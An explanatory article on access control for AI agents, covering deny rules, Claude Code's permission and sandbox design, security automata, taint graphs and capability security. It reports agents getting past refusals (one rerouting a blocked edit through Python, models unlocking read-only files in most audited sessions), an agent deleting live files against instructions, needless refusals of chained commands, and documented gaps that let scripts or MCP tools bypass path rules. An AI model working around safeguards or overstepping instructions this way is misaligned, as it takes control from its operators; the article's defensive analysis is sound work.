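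Two of his further claims do not hold up. He states that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would put it among problems with no known fast general method. But a fast method follows from his own definition. One can compute the closure of the set to confirm that it reaches a forbidden node, then repeat the computation with each member left out in turn to confirm that the closure no longer does. For a set of ten tools, that takes at most eleven runs of a fast algorithm. His claim could be true only if P equalled NP, which nearly all computer scientists believe is false. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets is a different task, and it can take very long.

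Spera also claims diminishing returns, meaning that a node adds no more to a large set than to a small one. His three-node example contradicts this. Adding the second node to an empty set yields one new node, but adding it to a set containing the first yields two, the second node and the forbidden one. An operator should not rely on the paper's guarantee for choosing additions greedily, one at a time, because it depends on this claim.

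Spera also measured how often joint requirements occur in practice. Of 900 recorded tasks from two public collections, 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several earlier results together (47.4% in one collection and 36.5% in the other). This suggests a model that links tools only in pairs would misdescribe a large share of ordinary agent work. The study did not measure harm or how many agents can reach a forbidden outcome, and Spera says the figure does not represent safety incidents. In the larger collection, an automatic rule identified the joint requirements. Two people labelled a tenth of the tasks by hand and largely agreed with each other, but Spera acknowledges that he still lacks an independent measure of how often the rule errs. He planned to repeat the study on two more collections.

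Tests with actual attacks bear more directly on safety. *Unsafe Only in Combination*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examines agents that have an untrusted message, a private database and a tool that sends data out, each of which may be useful and harmless alone. Its defence represents dangerous combinations as weighted hyperarcs, which are graph links that can join more than two items, and makes the least disruptive change to an unsafe call. Across three sets of test tasks, the defence cut the attack success rate from 27.03% to 1.18%. This suggests that much of the danger in those tests came from combinations that a designer can describe in advance.

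### Tools that run programs

This kind of listing doesn't work for a tool like `run_code`, which is an interpreter, software that runs whatever program it is given. It can produce almost any outcome within the agent's reach by itself, so every deny set has to include it.

Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in mathematical logic, rules out a perfect check that permits harmless programs and refuses the rest. No algorithm can decide for every program whether what the program computes has a given property, except for properties that all programs share or all lack. The same reasoning applies to effects on files. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will overwrite the ledger. For any program, we could write a new one that runs the original inside a simulated computer that cannot touch the real files, then overwrites the ledger once the simulation ends. The new program would overwrite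 the ledger if and only if the original finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

The theorem still allows for checkers that refuse some harmless programs. For example, an operator can permit ten scripts that someone has read and refuse all other programs. If every program has a time limit, the question becomes decidable in principle, because a checker can run the program on a copy of the folder until the time is up. But the program may act differently on the real folder if the date or a web page it reads has changed. Letting the program run and restricting which files and addresses it can reach is usually more practical, but deny rules on tool calls cannot impose those restrictions.

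Interpreters can also be hard to recognise. A database tool that accepts any query may delete tables as well as read them. Even `write_file` can lead to code execution if another program in the firm runs scripts from the shared folder every night. Then `write_file` alone may be enough for outcome B, and an operator who considered only the agent's own tools would have left it off the list.

### When calls can change permissions

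The analysis so far assumes that permissions stay the same while the agent works. But some tools change them, for example by sharing a folder, creating an account or starting another agent. If the agent has such tools, the operator also has to know whether a series of calls could give someone a right they should not have.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studies this question in general. It describes permissions as a table with a row for each subject (a user or running program), a column for each object (such as a file), and a list of rights in each cell. A command checks that certain rights are present, then changes the table through a series of basic operations. The six basic operations are entering or deleting a right, and creating or destroying a subject or an object. In one example, a process called Sam takes four commands to create two files and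 give another process, Joe, the right to run one and read the other. A table is safe for a given right if no series of commands can put that right in a cell that did not already hold it.

"Protection in Operating Systems" proves that no algorithm can decide, for every system and every starting table of permissions, whether a subject could eventually gain a given right. The proof builds a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, out of permissions. Each cell of the tape is a subject, and each subject owns the next one to keep the cells in order. The rights a subject holds over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is currently at that cell, the machine's state. One command carries out one step of the machine. A particular right appears in the table only if the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can decide whether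 an arbitrary machine will. The commands contain no loops and run no programs, so the question is undecidable even when commands only check and change permissions.

Some systems can still be proved safe despite this result. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to grammars, where no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, yet designers can prove that the grammar of a particular programming language is not. The office agent is an easy case. Its seven permitted tools give nobody a new right to `ledger.csv` or `salaries.csv`, so both files are safe in this sense. But the agent can still reach outcomes A and B with rights it already has. Proving that rights cannot spread is therefore separate from proving that an agent cannot misuse the rights it holds.

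Restricting the commands makes the general question decidable, but answering it is often still slow. If each command performs only one basic operation, an algorithm can determine whether a right can leak. When the commands are part of the input, this problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A leak has a short proof, which is the list of commands that causes it. Harrison and colleagues thought it likely that safety has no equally short proof in general for an auditor to check. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found that part of the NP-completeness argument had wrongly assumed that deletions could be ignored. If no command creates subjects or objects, the question is again decidable but PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder still.

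Safety can be much faster to decide in narrower models. According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder, also in 1976, described a specific system in which an algorithm can decide safety in time proportional to the system's size. Minsky and Sandhu later used other models to study what separates decidable cases from undecidable ones.

*Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (Tan, Davies and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a version of Next Generation Access Control, an American standard for attribute-based rules. In the version analyzed, a user gains access to a resource through a chain of links between users, attributes and resources, and commands can add or remove links. With a finite number of possible users, attributes and resources, and one operation per command, safety is decidable but coNP-complete.

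Their algorithm is still far better than trying every possibility. Its worst case grows roughly as 1.45 to the power of *n*, where *n* is the number of possible links, rather than 2 to the power of *n*. For 40 links, that is just under three million cases instead of more than a trillion. Common security rules, such as one against the same person both preparing and authorising paychecks, bring the algorithm close to this worst case. That rule makes the two attributes mutually exclusive, and Tan and colleagues found that groups of such attributes are a serious obstacle for the algorithm, even though they make fraud harder. An operator can avoid the problem by giving the agent no tool that changes permissions, since the fast closure check is then enough for any outcome whose hyperarcs are known.

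## What a coding agent's permission rules cover

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Bash tool much like `run_code`. It runs shell commands, the typed instructions that programmers use to start other programs, so the model can run tests, install software or do almost anything else the programmer could do on the same computer. The agent also has tools for reading, editing and searching files and for fetching web pages, so it can do many things in at least two ways. Anthropic's documentation of 25 November 2026 describes in unusual detail which calls the permission rules match and which they miss.

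### Deny, then ask, then allow

A rule in Claude Code names a tool and can include a pattern in parentheses. For example, `Read(./.env)` matches attempts to read a file called `.env`, which often holds passwords. `Bash(git push *)` matches commands that begin with `git push`, which sends code to a shared server. Besides deny rules, Claude Code also has ask rules, which make the program wait for the user's approval, and allow rules, which let a matching call run without a prompt.

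Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches, even if a later one is more specific. An operator who denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers every command for Amazon's cloud, therefore can't make an exception by allowing the harmless `Bash(aws s3 ls)`. The same order applies across settings files, so programmers can add to their employer's deny rules but can't cancel them with allow rules.

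A new deny rule can usually only add refusals, as in the formula for deny lists, but file paths are an exception. A deny pattern that starts with an exclamation mark unblocks files that earlier entries from the same source had blocked. For example, `Read(!sample.env)` makes the sample file readable again if it comes after `Read(*.env)`, but does nothing if it comes before, so anyone auditing such a list has to read it in order.

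Unlike Microsoft's agent for cloud systems, Claude Code still applies its deny rules after a hook has approved a call. However, a mod, another kind of add-on that users can install, can approve a call that a deny rule blocks if the computer has no company-managed settings and the user has no Team or Enterprise login. If either is present, the call stays blocked unless the organization changes that default.

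### Removing a tool or restricting it

A deny rule that contains only a tool's name, such as `Bash`, hides the tool from the model, much as Uppala's proxy did. A rule with a pattern, such as `Bash(rm *)`, leaves the tool available and blocks matching calls when the model makes them. Denying the whole tool therefore disables every sufficient set that contains it, while a pattern blocks only some of the tool's uses.

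Without Bash the agent can't run a program's tests, so most programmers will want to keep it and deny command patterns instead. An operator who removes it should check for other tools that run commands, such as PowerShell, the Windows equivalent, which has its own permission rules.

Some rules look right but have no effect. Claude Code accepts the rule `Grep(docs/**)`, but the rule does not stop its Grep tool from searching that folder. The operator has to write `Read(docs/**)` instead. If a settings file contains a rule on one argument of an MCP tool, Claude Code skips the rule and lists it as invalid, so the operator has to pass it on the command line. A rule on an argument also can't match a call if the model omits that argument.

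Programmers often write prohibitions in `CLAUDE.md`, a file of instructions for the model. According to Anthropic, this text shapes what the model tries to do but does not change what Claude Code allows. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined 481 public files of this kind and found that only about 4% to 16% of their security rules had an equivalent among the built-in controls, depending on how close a match Yan required. "Never run `npm publish`" translates directly into a deny rule, but "Never put customer secrets in logs" does not, because someone has to judge what counts as a secret. The estimate covers only the rules that Yan's search method found, which was about two thirds of them in a manual check. Yan did not test whether the controls always worked.

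### How Claude Code reads a shell command

One line of shell text can contain several commands. Suppose the operator denies `Bash(git push *)` and allows `Bash(npm test *)`, and the agent sends `timeout 30 npm test && git push origin main`. This line runs the tests with a limit of thirty seconds and, if they pass, sends the code to the server. Claude Code handles it as follows:

1. It splits the text at `&&` into two commands. It also splits at the other usual separators, and deny rules reach commands nested inside loops or inside other commands.
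2. It removes `timeout 30`, because `timeout` is on a built-in list of wrappers, programs that only run another program.
3. It compares each command with the rules. `npm test` matches the allow rule, and `git push origin main` matches the deny rule.
4. It refuses the whole call, so the tests don't run either.

Claude Code refuses a command line if any command in it matches a deny rule, and runs the line without a prompt only if every command in it is allowed to run without one. If it can't fully parse a line, it asks the user rather than assuming that the line only reads data.

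This caution can also stop work that a rule was never written to stop. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes researchers who kept part of their code away from a coding agent and counted 64 refusals in seven weeks of ordinary work. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands, and the host refused the whole chain although only one command contained a protected name. The researchers caution that the counts do not support a rate.

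Even after commands are split, a deny rule still matches text, so it may miss the same program if the model starts it with a differently written command. Anthropic says that a deny rule on shell commands covers the form the model usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

Anthropic advises using the sandbox when a restriction must hold. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code checks a command's text before the command runs, while in the sandbox, the operating system limits what the running process can reach, even if the command does more than its name suggests.

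The same limit applies to web access. An operator can restrict WebFetch, the agent's web tool, to a single domain. But Anthropic warns that this does not restrict the agent's network access if Bash is also allowed, because programs run from the shell can make web requests.

### Two paths to the same files

The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, guidance last updated in August 2026, describes two ways the agent can reach a user's files. Permission rules on file paths govern the built-in file tools, which run inside the Claude Code process. The sandbox governs Bash and the programs it starts, so a control on one route does not automatically cover the other. According to the university, the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything the agent reads.

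The coverage is slightly different in Anthropic's November text, where deny rules on reading or editing a path also apply to file commands that Claude Code recognizes in the shell, such as `cat` and `sed`, and to files that a command names as its input or output through redirection. They do not apply to commands that read files without naming them, or to programs that open files themselves, such as a Python script. If the office agent worked this way, a deny rule on `salaries.csv` would stop the file tool and recognized shell commands from reading the file, but a short script could still read it.

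Anthropic says it added the check on redirected input in version 2.1.257, so the same deny rule also covers less on older installations. The rules cover links between files fairly thoroughly. When a file tool requests a path that is a link, a deny rule applies if it matches either the link or the file it points to.

The sandbox has the opposite gap. Anthropic notes that a sandbox limit on reading does not stop the built-in `Read` tool. But Claude Code merges the paths from its permission rules into the sandbox's configuration, so a `Read` deny rule should cover both the tool and the shell when the sandbox is on. The same limit written only as a sandbox setting covers the shell alone. Firms that manage their employees' settings have another reason to prefer a permission rule. According to the University of Vermont, users cannot re-allow what a managed deny rule forbids, but they can loosen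 the sandbox's limits on reading.

A local MCP server can provide a third way around the path rules. It runs outside the sandbox with the user's full access, and Anthropic does not list MCP tools among the tools those rules cover. An operator who installs a server with its own file tool should restrict that tool by name.

### Bugs and first-hand reports

The gaps described so far are part of the documented design. Deny rules can also fail because of bugs, which let through calls the software was supposed to refuse and can be fixed with an update. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) reports that Anthropic has fixed the check between hooks and deny rules three times, after different kinds of hook response got past a deny rule. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists a user's complaint that Claude Code read a denied credentials folder through another tool. That could be a bug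 or one of the documented gaps, and one user's complaint isn't enough to tell which.

Laura Bell Main (2026) gives a fuller account of substitution in *Claude Code deny rules*. She was building a training course in secure programming, with the software in one repository (a project folder with its history) and the teaching material in another. Both had a folder named `content`. She wrote the deny rule `Edit(./content/**)` to protect the one in the software repository. But `./` refers to the current directory, so when the agent moved to the other repository, the rule blocked the `content` folder where it was supposed to work and left the intended one unprotected.

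When Claude Code refused the edit, the agent reported the refusal and made the same change with Python from the shell. Bell Main told it to carry on. After further refusals the agent used Python again, and it later admitted that it should have asked first. No harm was done, because the agent was doing work she wanted in a folder she had not meant to block. But it could have used the same route, which Anthropic documents, to reach a folder she did mean to protect.

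Before the repair, a review by another AI agent found further problems. Bell Main's guard hooks let calls through when a helper program was missing, and nothing prevented the coding agent from editing its own settings. She decided not to trust a one-character correction to the path until she had tested it. She planned to try both an edit and a shell write to the protected folder, from several starting directories. This is a good way to test any file rule because it checks whether the file can change as well as whether a particular call fails.

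The problem also occurs outside Claude Code. In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails*, Markus Eisele describes a hook he wrote to keep another agent, Bob Shell, from editing files outside two folders. He attached the hook to `write_file`, but the agent made its edits with `apply_diff`, which the hook didn't cover. He had asked for those edits, and he noticed the gap only when he looked through the tool calls. He then extended the hook to four editing tools, but it still didn't cover the shell.

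Another incident did much more damage but is weaker evidence about deny rules. In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location. The cleanup followed the junctions and deleted the live files they pointed to. It also deleted the stored copies that the version-control program Git would have needed to restore those files.

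TechRadar's story is based on a Reddit post that has since been deleted, and it mentions no deny rule, so it is not evidence that one failed. The story also does not make clear whether the agent wrote a cleanup script or used an existing command. The difference matters because Claude Code's path rules do not apply to a script that opens and deletes files itself. The built-in sandbox would also have been unavailable if the agent was running directly on Windows.

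### How often agents look for another route

These reports show that an agent may get around a refusal, but not how often. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, come closest to measuring this. They continued 100 real coding sessions, using a language model to simulate both the user and the computer. In each session, the user's request required changing a particular file, and the computer reported that the file was read-only. Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro each tried to unlock the file or make the change another way in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions.

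An agent could reasonably mistake a read-only error for a fault, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a `CLAUDE.md` rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never looked for a way around the lock, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 sessions. As in Uppala's tests, the effect of a written rule depended on the model.

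*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) found far fewer attempts. Dhuri switched off the permission prompts in Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model), then gave the agents tasks in which a forbidden shortcut was available. In some tasks, a service refused the agent's request, but an older address marked "do not use" would have completed the job. A gate in front of the service logged forbidden requests and blocked all of them. OpenCode made such requests in 5 of 90 gated steps, and the other two agents made none.

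The difference probably comes largely from the situations. Lim and Neo's lock blocked the very edit the user wanted and could be mistaken for a fault, while several of Dhuri's shortcuts carried a warning. Neither study measures how often a Claude model looks for a workaround after a Claude Code deny rule blocks a call. Lim and Neo did not test any Claude model, and they used file permissions rather than deny rules. Claude Code made no forbidden request in Dhuri's 30 gated steps, but with so few steps, the true rate could still be nearly 10%. Lim and Neo also quote Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5, which mentions "rare instances of attempts to circumvent restrictions" without giving a rate.

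Some weaker models often retry tool calls that were blocked. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a test of formally verified rules for tool calls, the small model Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions when calls were refused without an explanation. With explanations, it made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions. Across all the models tested, agents later completed 5.5% of refused actions properly without explanations and 9.1% with them, for instance by first getting the user's confirmation.

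A high rate of rerouting isn't necessarily bad, because the operator may want the agent to find another route. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve coding agents on 89 tasks while the operating system restricted their network access, files and privileges. Under the strictest limits, a third of the runs with complete records hit at least one block. Yet on the 82 tasks that the paper showed could still be solved, agents stopped early in only 2.7% of runs, compared with 2.4% without restrictions. On two tasks that the paper examined closely, almost all the added cost came from building workarounds, such as compiling a tool from source.

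Many of those detours were legitimate. When the limits blocked the usual download site for R, a statistics language, an agent could install the same packages from a permitted site. That is fine if the operator only wanted fewer outside connections, but it defeats the rule's purpose if the operator blocked the first site because its packages might be unsafe.

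## Rules that take earlier calls into account

Tuesday's harmless email and Wednesday's leak both contained the sentence "The figure is 4,200", but the agent had read `salaries.csv` only before sending Wednesday's. The smallest fix is to record earlier calls and let the rules refer to that record.

### A rule with two states

Suppose the firm moves `salaries.csv` into the folder `/hr`, and the operator adds a rule that blocks any email to an address outside the firm after the agent has read a file in `/hr`. The earlier restrictions stay, so the agent can't run programs and can fetch only the page with exchange rates.

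Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), describes a simple machine for enforcing such rules, the security automaton. It has a set of states, a starting state, a set of possible inputs (here, tool calls) and a transition function, which takes the current state and the next call and gives the new state. If the function gives no new state, the monitor stops the call. One of Schneider's own examples forbids sending messages after reading a file, and the office rule has the same form:

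| Current state | Call | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (the starting state) | `read_file` with a path in `/hr` | Exposed |
| Clean | Any other call | Clean |
| Exposed | `send_email` to an outside address | None, so the monitor refuses |
| Exposed | Any other call | Exposed |

Over one working day, the rule might decide as follows:

1. The agent reads a supplier's invoice. The state stays clean.
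2. It emails the supplier, "The figure is 4,200." The monitor allows this.
3. The employee asks what a colleague earns, and the agent reads `/hr/salaries.csv`. The state changes to exposed.
4. The agent shows the employee the answer. The monitor allows this too.
5. A hidden instruction in another document makes the agent email the supplier, "The figure is 4,200." The monitor refuses.
6. The employee asks the agent to tell the firm's auditor that Thursday's meeting has moved. The monitor refuses this email as well.

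The rule treats the two identical emails differently. Because it ignores the text, it also stops both figures that the model has rounded or written as words and the harmless note to the auditor.

The rule still doesn't stop leaks that span two sessions. Suppose the agent saves a summary of the pay figures in the shared folder as `notes.txt`, and the employee closes the session. The next session starts in the clean state. If the agent then reads `notes.txt` and emails its contents to a supplier, the monitor allows both calls because neither involves `/hr`. The operator could carry the state over between sessions, but then the agent could never email a supplier again after answering one question about pay. To prevent the leak without that restriction, the operator needs a label that stays with the figures when the agent copies them.

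### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider also asked which policies any monitor of this kind could enforce. His monitor watches the steps of a running program and stops the program just before a violation. It has no information about what the program will do later, or what it would have done in other circumstances. A policy that such a monitor can enforce must therefore meet three conditions:

- It judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
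- Once a run has broken the policy, no later step can put that right.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and they all forbid some bad event. Deny rules on single calls are safety properties, and so are history-based access control rules, as Basin (2012) notes. A promise that something good will happen later is usually not a safety property. In Schneider's example, a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it.

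An exact rule against leaking salaries does not meet the first condition. Wednesday's email leaks a salary because its text depends on the salary. If the file had said 4,300, the email would have said 4,300, while Tuesday's email would have stayed the same. Establishing this requires comparing the actual run with a run in which the file was different, and a monitor has only the actual run.

Schneider concludes that no monitor can enforce this kind of policy exactly. Monitors that prevent leaks enforce a stricter policy, which also rules out some harmless runs. A better rule than the one about `/hr` may well block fewer harmless emails, but no rule that relies only on what has happened so far can block every leak without also blocking some harmless emails.

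A monitor can't enforce even some safety properties, because it has to be able to stop the forbidden step. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a given number of seconds for a resource, which a monitor can't enforce because it can't stop time from passing. The same limit applies to tools that run on Anthropic's servers, since the operator's program can't stop those calls.

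The monitor must also keep its state where the agent can't change it. If the host stored the word "exposed" in a file in the shared folder, the agent could overwrite it with `write_file`. The office rule needs only one bit of state per session, but because MCP no longer has sessions, the operator's software has to work out which calls belong together.

Schneider also warns that his own example works only if every way of sending a message counts as sending and every way of reading a file counts as reading, and that some of those ways may be hard to find. In the office, the agent could use `move_file` to take the salary file out of `/hr` and then read it from there. The operator therefore has to refuse such a move or treat it as a read.

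Most agent hosts refuse a single call and let the model continue, whereas Schneider's monitor ends the program. According to Schneider, letting the program continue after a refusal does not change which policies a monitor can enforce.

### How common dangerous chains are

Before writing rules about sequences, an operator needs to find the sequences that matter. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, searched for them automatically in 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools. They looked for ways in which a user's request or outside content could make an agent run commands or code, contact unintended network addresses, or alter database queries and page templates. They counted as follows:

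1. They scanned each tool's code for risky functions, such as one that runs a command, and kept the tools whose input could reach such a function. This left 199 tools.
2. From each of these, they worked backwards to other tools that could supply its input, either directly or through a shared file or database. This gave 2,388 candidate chains.
3. For each chain, they wrote a request to the agent and revised it until the agent used the right tools in the right order five times out of five. They succeeded for 2,213 chains.
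4. They put test input into these chains and counted a vulnerability only if the harmful effect occurred.

Of the 365 distinct vulnerabilities found in 19 of the 20 applications, 302 (83%) needed several tools and 63 needed only one. A tester who tried each tool separately would therefore have missed most of them. A manual check of 200 candidate chains found that 183 reflected real connections between tools.

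The figure of 365 vulnerabilities counts routes more than faulty tools. Every chain ends in one of the 199 risky tools, so some of those tools must be the endpoint of several chains. Repairing at most 199 tools would close all 365 vulnerabilities. This fits Wu and colleagues' advice to put checks at the end of the chain, for example by replacing a tool that runs any command with one that fills in a fixed template.

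The threat also differs from the one in the office. In 225 of the 365 cases, the harmful input came from a malicious user of the agent. Only the other 140 correspond to prompt injection, with the harmful input coming from outside content such as a web page. Since Wu and colleagues looked for untrusted input reaching a powerful function, their count is weak evidence of how often an agent can read private data and then send it out, as in outcome B.

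### From a sequence to a graph

AgentGuard, the Fudan University system, could apply the `/hr` rule because its policies can refer to earlier calls. It can also have a language model judge a sequence of calls. Luo and colleagues list protection for several cooperating agents as future work, so a rule about one agent's history may not cover figures that the agent passes to another.

A rule like this requires knowing which tools read private data and which can send it out. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes software that collects these facts from a tool's description, the requests it makes to the operating system, trial runs with imitation services, and its source code. Ravindran and Deochake then write rules over these facts in Answer Set Programming, a logic language. One example combines a tool that queries a database with a tool that updates GitHub projects. Each is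 acceptable by itself, but the system refuses a GitHub update that would send database records outside.

The rules produced the correct decision in all 20 test scenarios, 12 with a single call and 8 with several. But the scenarios and rules were designed together, so this result mainly confirms that the software works as intended.

Ravindran and Deochake also removed the rules about combinations from a version written as ordinary program code. With only checks on single calls left, it still decided all 12 single-call scenarios correctly, but only 4 of the 8 longer ones, and all four mistakes let an unsafe sequence through. They conclude that combinations are the harder part of the problem. That may be so, but this test was bound to favour that conclusion because it removed the very rules needed to stop the unsafe sequences.

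A language model that judged the same facts also needed explicit rules. It decided all 20 scenarios correctly with full instructions, but only 15 without the rules and the list of risky combinations. In the other five, it blocked four harmless scenarios and allowed an unsafe one.

The automaton for `/hr` treats every email after the salary file as suspect, whatever the email is based on. FORGE, a monitor that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe, records what may have influenced each step. It builds a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with an arrow from each event to every later event that may depend on it. The operator writes rules in Datalog, the database rule language that Spera also used. One policy against leaks works like this:

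- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event.
- An event carries a secret if it is sensitive input or depends on an event that carries a secret.
- The monitor refuses an email to an outside address if the email is tainted and carries a secret.

Before each call, FORGE waits until the graph includes everything the call may depend on. It then evaluates the rules and either releases the call or refuses it and gives the reason. Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that a call the rules forbid will not run, provided that the monitor intercepts every relevant call and the recorded facts are right. The guarantee does not ensure that the operator has written the right rules.

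In the office, this policy would let the agent tell the auditor about Thursday's meeting even after reading the salaries, as long as it had read nothing from outside the firm. But in FORGE, each reply from the model depends on every message in the conversation it received. If a supplier's invoice is anywhere in that conversation, FORGE treats the note to the auditor as tainted and refuses it. The graph is therefore much better at distinguishing between agents that receive different messages than between tasks in one long conversation. Unlike the simpler rule, the policy doesn't stop an agent that has read no outside text from putting a salary in an email by mistake.

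In a test of this policy and a stricter one based on security clearances, an outside document contained instructions for an agent to send secret merger plans to an outsider. The attack succeeded in 5 of 5 runs when only a prompt forbade it, and in 0 of 5 with each FORGE set-up. The agent completed a harmless email task in every run. All runs used one attack scenario and one model, GPT-4.1-mini. Five runs without a success are statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%, but the result is stronger evidence than that figure suggests, because the rules refuse the email regardless of how the model came to write it. A single scenario can't show whether the rules and the recorded facts would cover other attacks.

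The larger tests show more of FORGE's effect on task completion. On AgentDojo, the collection of simulated tasks also used to test MetaPermit, Palumbo and colleagues added FORGE to a prompting defence, and the attack success rate fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. The share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. A stricter policy, based on information-flow control, stopped attacks about as well, but only 33.2% of tasks were completed under it.

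Rules about earlier steps can also help an agent complete its tasks. In simulated customer service for an airline, FORGE checked conditions such as whether the customer had asked for checked bags before the agent added any to a booking. The average share of tasks completed rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, probably because each refusal told the agent what to correct. In a similar simulation for a shop, it rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%. The median check took less than a millisecond, but the extra exchanges after refusals took longer.

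*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes SEAgent, which also uses a graph. Its nodes are the agents and tools, and its arrows show information moving between them. At each new tool call, SEAgent searches the graph for patterns the operator described in advance, and blocks the call or gives a warning if it finds one. For outcome B, the pattern could be a path from a tool that reads salaries, through any number of agents, to a tool that sends email outside. This pattern would still match if one agent read the file and another wrote the email.

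Small samples are common in this research. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) compares three sets of rules on 12 attack sequences and 12 harmless ones, each five steps long. With so few cases, its confidence intervals are wide, and even a result of 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate of 74%.

### What refusing combinations costs

An operator can check combinations of tools before the agent starts. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system called the Dynamic Security Control Compositor. (Chris Schneider is not the Fred Schneider who described security automata.) Each tool has a policy that states the highest sensitivity of the data it handles, on a rising scale of public, internal, confidential and restricted. The policy also states whether the tool can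 send data out, which parts of the network it may run in and how long a session with it may last.

When an agent asks for a set of tools, the compositor merges their policies and keeps the strictest value for each setting. The session takes the highest sensitivity, the shortest time limit and only the parts of the network that all the tools share. Adding a tool can therefore never loosen the merged policy. The compositor has to check the whole set at once, because every two of three tools can share part of the network even when all three have no part in common. If the merged policy contradicts itself, the session doesn't start.

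During a session, the compositor records the highest sensitivity level of the data the agent has touched, much like the office automaton but with four levels. In one example, an agent queries a database of employee salaries and later tries to upload a file to the cloud. The compositor allows the query, then blocks the upload and ends the session. Under the paper's own policies, however, the check at the start would already have rejected a set of tools that includes both the database and the upload, so the example shows only the check that runs during the session.

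Schneider and colleagues tried every pair and every group of three among 16 policies, which together govern 32 tools. They did this in two modes. In clearance mode, every tool must be cleared for the most sensitive data in the set, so only tools at the same level can work together. Taint mode drops this requirement but still keeps sensitive data away from tools that send data outside.

| Combination | Number tried | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
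|---|---|---|---|
| Two policies | 120 | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Three policies | 560 | 95.5% | 60.5% |

These percentages don't measure lost work, because no agent performed any tasks and nobody would want many of the blocked combinations. Schneider and colleagues also point out that the rates depend on how the catalogue distributes its policies across the four levels. In clearance mode, a difference in level accounts for 91 of the 95 blocked pairs. A firm whose tools mostly handle data at the same level would see far fewer refusals.

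The email policy better shows what the office would lose, because it cannot be combined with any of the other 15 policies in either mode. With this catalogue, the office agent could start a session that lets it send email or one that lets it read files, but not one that allows both, so it could not write to a supplier about the supplier's own invoice.

Schneider and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that nobody can take back leaked data, whereas if the compositor blocks legitimate work, someone notices, finds the responsible policy in the log and corrects it. This is a good argument for protecting salary data, but it is weaker for an agent that spends most of its day writing to suppliers, because its operator would soon have to loosen the policies or stop using the agent.

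They also suggest splitting long jobs into shorter ones with fewer tools. The office could answer questions about pay in one session and write to suppliers in another. But each new session starts at the public level unless someone states how sensitive its incoming data is, so a note saved by the first session could still bring salary figures into the second. The split is much safer if the supplier session has no access to `/hr` or to any folder the pay session can write to. It could then email suppliers freely, because it couldn't open any file containing a salary from the pay session.

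## Capabilities: granting only the authority a task needs

An agent session that can't open any file containing a salary needs no rule against emailing salaries. Capability-based security applies this idea to whole systems. A program begins with no access, and whoever launches it gives it a reference to each resource it needs. Each unforgeable reference, called a capability, identifies one resource and grants the right to use it.

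### References that carry their own rights

According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966. They described a hypothetical operating system for a shared computer, in which each running program has a list of capabilities. Each entry names an object, such as a stretch of memory, and specifies what the program may do with it, for example read it but not write to it. The program refers to an object by its position in the list, so it cannot refer to an object that isn't on the list.

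A program can also start a second program with an empty list, copy entries into it one at a time, and remove them later. It can copy only entries it holds itself. One use for this was debugging, because a faulty procedure can't destroy the user's files without a capability for them. An operator is in a similar position with an agent, because nobody can predict the agent's next call with certainty.

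### The confused deputy

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), describes an accident that convinced him capabilities were necessary. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

1. Tymshare kept its compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.
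2. Staff made the compiler collect usage statistics in the file `(SYSX)STAT`. So that it could write there, they gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.
3. The same directory held the company's billing records, in `(SYSX)BILL`.
4. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found the license and allowed the write. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

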